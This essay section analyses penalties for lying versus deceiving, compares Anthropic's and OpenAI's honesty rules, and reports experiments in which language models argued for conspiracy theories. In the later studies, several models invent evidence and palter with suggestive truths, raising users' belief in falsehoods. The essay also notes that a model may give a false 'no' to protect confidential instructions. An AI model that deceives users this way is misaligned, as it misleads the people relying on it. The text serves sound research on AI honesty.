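If neither decisions nor approval will do alone, a developer could penalise false statements and false beliefs separately. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, work out how the two penalties interact. A speaker knows something about the state of the world and wants the listener's estimate of it to be as high as possible. The available language is imperfect. A job applicant's grades, for example, are the literal record of her ability, but they may overstate or understate it. The speaker's payoff is:

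Payoff = P − (c/2) × (r − s − x)² − (e/2) × (P − E)²

Here r is the message, and P is the listener's estimate after hearing it. The speaker's information is s, and E is the best estimate based on s. The literally correct message is s + x, where x is the error in the language. The penalty for lying, which means departing from the literally correct message, is c. The penalty for deceiving, which means leaving the listener with an estimate different from the speaker's own, is e.

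Penalties for lying and for deceiving have opposite effects. A high penalty for lying keeps the speaker close to the literal message and reduces exaggeration, but the speaker then passes on the error in the language. With a high penalty for deceiving, the speaker corrects for that error. This makes the message more informative, so the listener relies on it more. Each unit of exaggeration would then move the listener's estimate further, which tempts the speaker to exaggerate more. A rational listener expects this and subtracts the average exaggeration.

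The table applies the model's formulas to a simple case in which the speaker knows the state exactly, and the state and the language error each have a variance of 1. Uncertainty starts at 1 and would fall to 0 with full disclosure.

| Lying cost c | Deception cost e | Average exaggeration | Uncertainty left | Expected cost to the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
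| 5 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9.10 | 0.01 | 4.18 |

In the last two rows, the speaker discloses nearly everything, but the expected penalties are very different. With a tiny lying cost, the speaker has to exaggerate enormously, and the expected penalties grow without limit as c approaches zero. Bertomeu and Cheynel show that the way to approach full disclosure with the lowest expected penalties is to penalize deception very heavily and keep the lying cost moderate. In the simple case, the best lying cost is 1 divided by the typical size of the language error, so the penalties should tolerate more literal untruth when the language is noisier.

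That result compares only equilibria in which messages and beliefs change linearly with the information. Without a penalty for lying, the listener learns nothing from such messages, but the speaker can still name ranges, as in Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk. Near full disclosure in the simple case, the speaker's loss is about 0.89 with ranges, compared with 1 under the best mix of penalties. So even in theory, some penalty for lying is not always better than none. The mix gives the smaller loss when the state varies at least 1.13 times as much as the language error.

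A penalty can also target messages that are both untrue and deceptive. This penalty, added to a very high deception cost, can bring nearly full disclosure at almost no expected cost to the speaker. But at that limit the penalties combine into a single squared term, so an understatement can cancel the penalty for leaving the listener with too high an estimate. Bertomeu and Cheynel offer this version as a conceptual point, not a literal scheme of fines.

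### When the listener is trusting

All of this assumes a listener who knows both costs, knows what the speaker wants and corrects perfectly for the average exaggeration. The experiments on trust suggest that many users of AI assistants do none of these things. The model also assumes that someone can measure beliefs well enough to penalise deception.

It is easy to replace the rational listener with one who simply adopts the message as her estimate. A speaker who knows this will, in the simple case, choose:

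r = s + (1 + c × x) / (c + e)

Her estimate is then too high by 1/(c + e) on average. A higher deception cost now reduces both this average error and the noise from the language, so for her the conflict between bias and informativeness disappears. A trusting listener might also happen to hear a message from a speaker who expects rational listeners. The table shows the average squared error of the listener's estimate in each situation. A listener who hears nothing has an error of 1.

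| Lying cost c | Deception cost e | Rational listener | Trusting listener, as the speaker expects | Trusting listener, when the speaker expects a rational one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 83 |

The case for a high deception cost also applies to trusting users, provided that the penalty depends on what they actually come to believe. With c = 1 and e = 10, their error is almost as small as a rational listener's. The case for tolerating untruth applies to them only in part. Cutting the lying cost to 0.1 looks excellent for rational listeners but leaves a trusting listener with an error of 0.83 at best and 83 at worst.

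Even the most efficient mix of penalties doesn't protect a listener who trusts the speaker when most other listeners are sceptical. The speaker's average exaggeration then equals the typical size of the language error. In the simple case, the trusting listener's squared error is 1, which is no better than if she had heard nothing. A developer who measured deception with a simulated listener that corrects for exaggeration could train an assistant that misleads the users who take it at its word.

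The lying cost matters most when beliefs are hard to measure. If the deception cost is only 0.1 and everyone is trusting, raising the lying cost from 0.1 to 10 cuts the squared error from about 25 to 0.99. This supports the practical case for checkable rules about statements, though an error of 0.99 is hardly better than silence. Requiring strict literal truth prevents the worst exaggeration, but it can't fix a language that is itself misleading.

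### Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules

Anthropic and OpenAI have published honesty rules that address both what an AI says and what its users come to believe. Anthropic's rules date from January 2026. OpenAI's are from the October 27, 2025 version, which the company has since updated.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Literal falsehoods | Claude should "basically never" lie; close to an absolute rule | Forbidden by default, but explicit instructions can allow them |
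| Misleading truths | Forbidden, including selective emphasis and misleading implicature | Misleading people is forbidden by default; selective emphasis is forbidden if it serves an agenda of the assistant's own |
| Omission | A weak duty to volunteer information, which other considerations can outweigh | Deliberately withholding something material counts as a lie by default |
| White lies | Forbidden by name, even about an unwelcome gift | The general default against untrue statements applies |

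The main difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's honesty rules is who can set them aside. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every policy and instruction has a level of authority, and the model follows the higher one when two conflict. The honesty rule has user-level authority, so a developer or user can explicitly override it. In OpenAI's example, a company builds a chatbot on GPT-4 and wants to hide this. If a user asks which model it uses, the bot may say it isn't sure. Under Anthropic's rules, a chatbot built on Claude may decline to confirm which model it uses but must never directly deny being Claude.

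The same contrast appears in how OpenAI treats secrets. It ranks the possible responses from best to worst as a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, a lie of commission, and revealing confidential information. If a refusal would give away an explicitly confidential instruction, the assistant may answer a direct question with a false "no". OpenAI expects this to happen almost only when someone is trying to extract the secret, and it forbids lying to protect instructions that are only assumed to be confidential.

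Both companies exempt statements that nobody takes as sincere, such as a persuasive essay the user requested or invented statistics in a satirical article. Anthropic also lets Claude explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, since the context makes the framework clear and the user can ask. Claude may choose what to emphasise out of kindness, but it shouldn't say anything false. If someone asks whether they could have saved a pet that died of a preventable illness, Claude shouldn't say that nothing could have been done, but it can say that things are clearer in hindsight than they were to the owner at the time.

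Reply B breaks both Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules if the assistant means to reassure the buyer, because it creates a false impression and withholds the evidence about the gearbox. Suppose a car dealer has told the assistant not to mention gearbox faults. Under Anthropic's rules, the assistant could probably decline to discuss the gearbox but could not offer the inspection as reassurance. Under OpenAI's rules, an explicit instruction can lift the ban on misleading users, although the dealer might be breaking OpenAI's separate usage policies.

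Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic judges its assistant's honesty by whether users make good decisions. Their rules mostly concern what the assistant tries to do. OpenAI forbids "intentionally untrue statements", and Anthropic forbids trying to create false impressions. An assistant that misleads people by accident may break neither company's rules. Tests of what users come to believe would still detect the damage, so they complement rules about intent.

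### What a rule about accurate claims achieved

Costello and colleagues tested what happens when a model has to mislead people with accurate claims. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as a faked moon landing, and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against it. In the first three studies, the researchers compared GPT-4o without its safeguards, the standard version, and the standard version instructed to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Another language model checked the claims.

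| GPT-4o version | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against | Change in belief after arguing for | Change in belief after arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 26.5% | 11.8% | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | 22.8% | 4.5% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Accurate claims only | 5.9% | 4.0% | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The instruction cut the harmful effect by more than half and did not significantly weaken the helpful one. This bears on the defence of useful lies. Arguing against a conspiracy theory usually moved people towards the truth, so a tester who looked only at the result would have excused the model's false claims. But the model without safeguards made about three times as many false claims in these conversations as the restricted one, and it was not measurably more persuasive.

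In about 15% of the conversations where the restricted model was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and it often argued the other side. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did promote the theory, it had 64% of the standard version's effect. By a rough calculation from these figures, weaker arguments account for about four of the rule's seven points of improvement, and the model's failure to follow the instruction accounts for about three.

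When the model followed both instructions, nearly two-thirds of the harm remained. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, since the model could still stress suggestive facts and leave out their context. A few false claims also remained, but false claims do not seem to be necessary, since belief still rose by 11.5 points in the most accurate quarter of the standard model's conversations arguing for a conspiracy theory.

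Participants didn't penalise the model for misleading them. With the safeguards removed, they rated its arguments higher when it promoted the theory (4.11 out of 5) than when it argued against it (3.84), and their trust in AI also rose more when it promoted the theory. A second conversation that corrected the false claims lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. Such a correction needs identifiable falsehoods, so it may work less well after a conversation made up of misleading truths.

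A fourth study tested newer models, with instructions that allowed them to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6 tried in 97%, about 41% of its claims were false, and belief rose by 23.2 points. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 also usually complied, and more than 80% of their claims were false. Anthropic's published rules against deceiving users are stricter than OpenAI's, but in this test the OpenAI model was the one that usually refused. One set of instructions can't establish how honest a developer's models are in general, but this result does show that published rules can't replace testing the models.

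The same study also measured something closer to a decision by asking participants to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and say how likely they were to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the share who would publish a post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for it, that share rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. A tester who looked only at willingness to post would have found little harm in the conversations where these three models argued for the theories, although they raised belief in them by 16 to 23 points.
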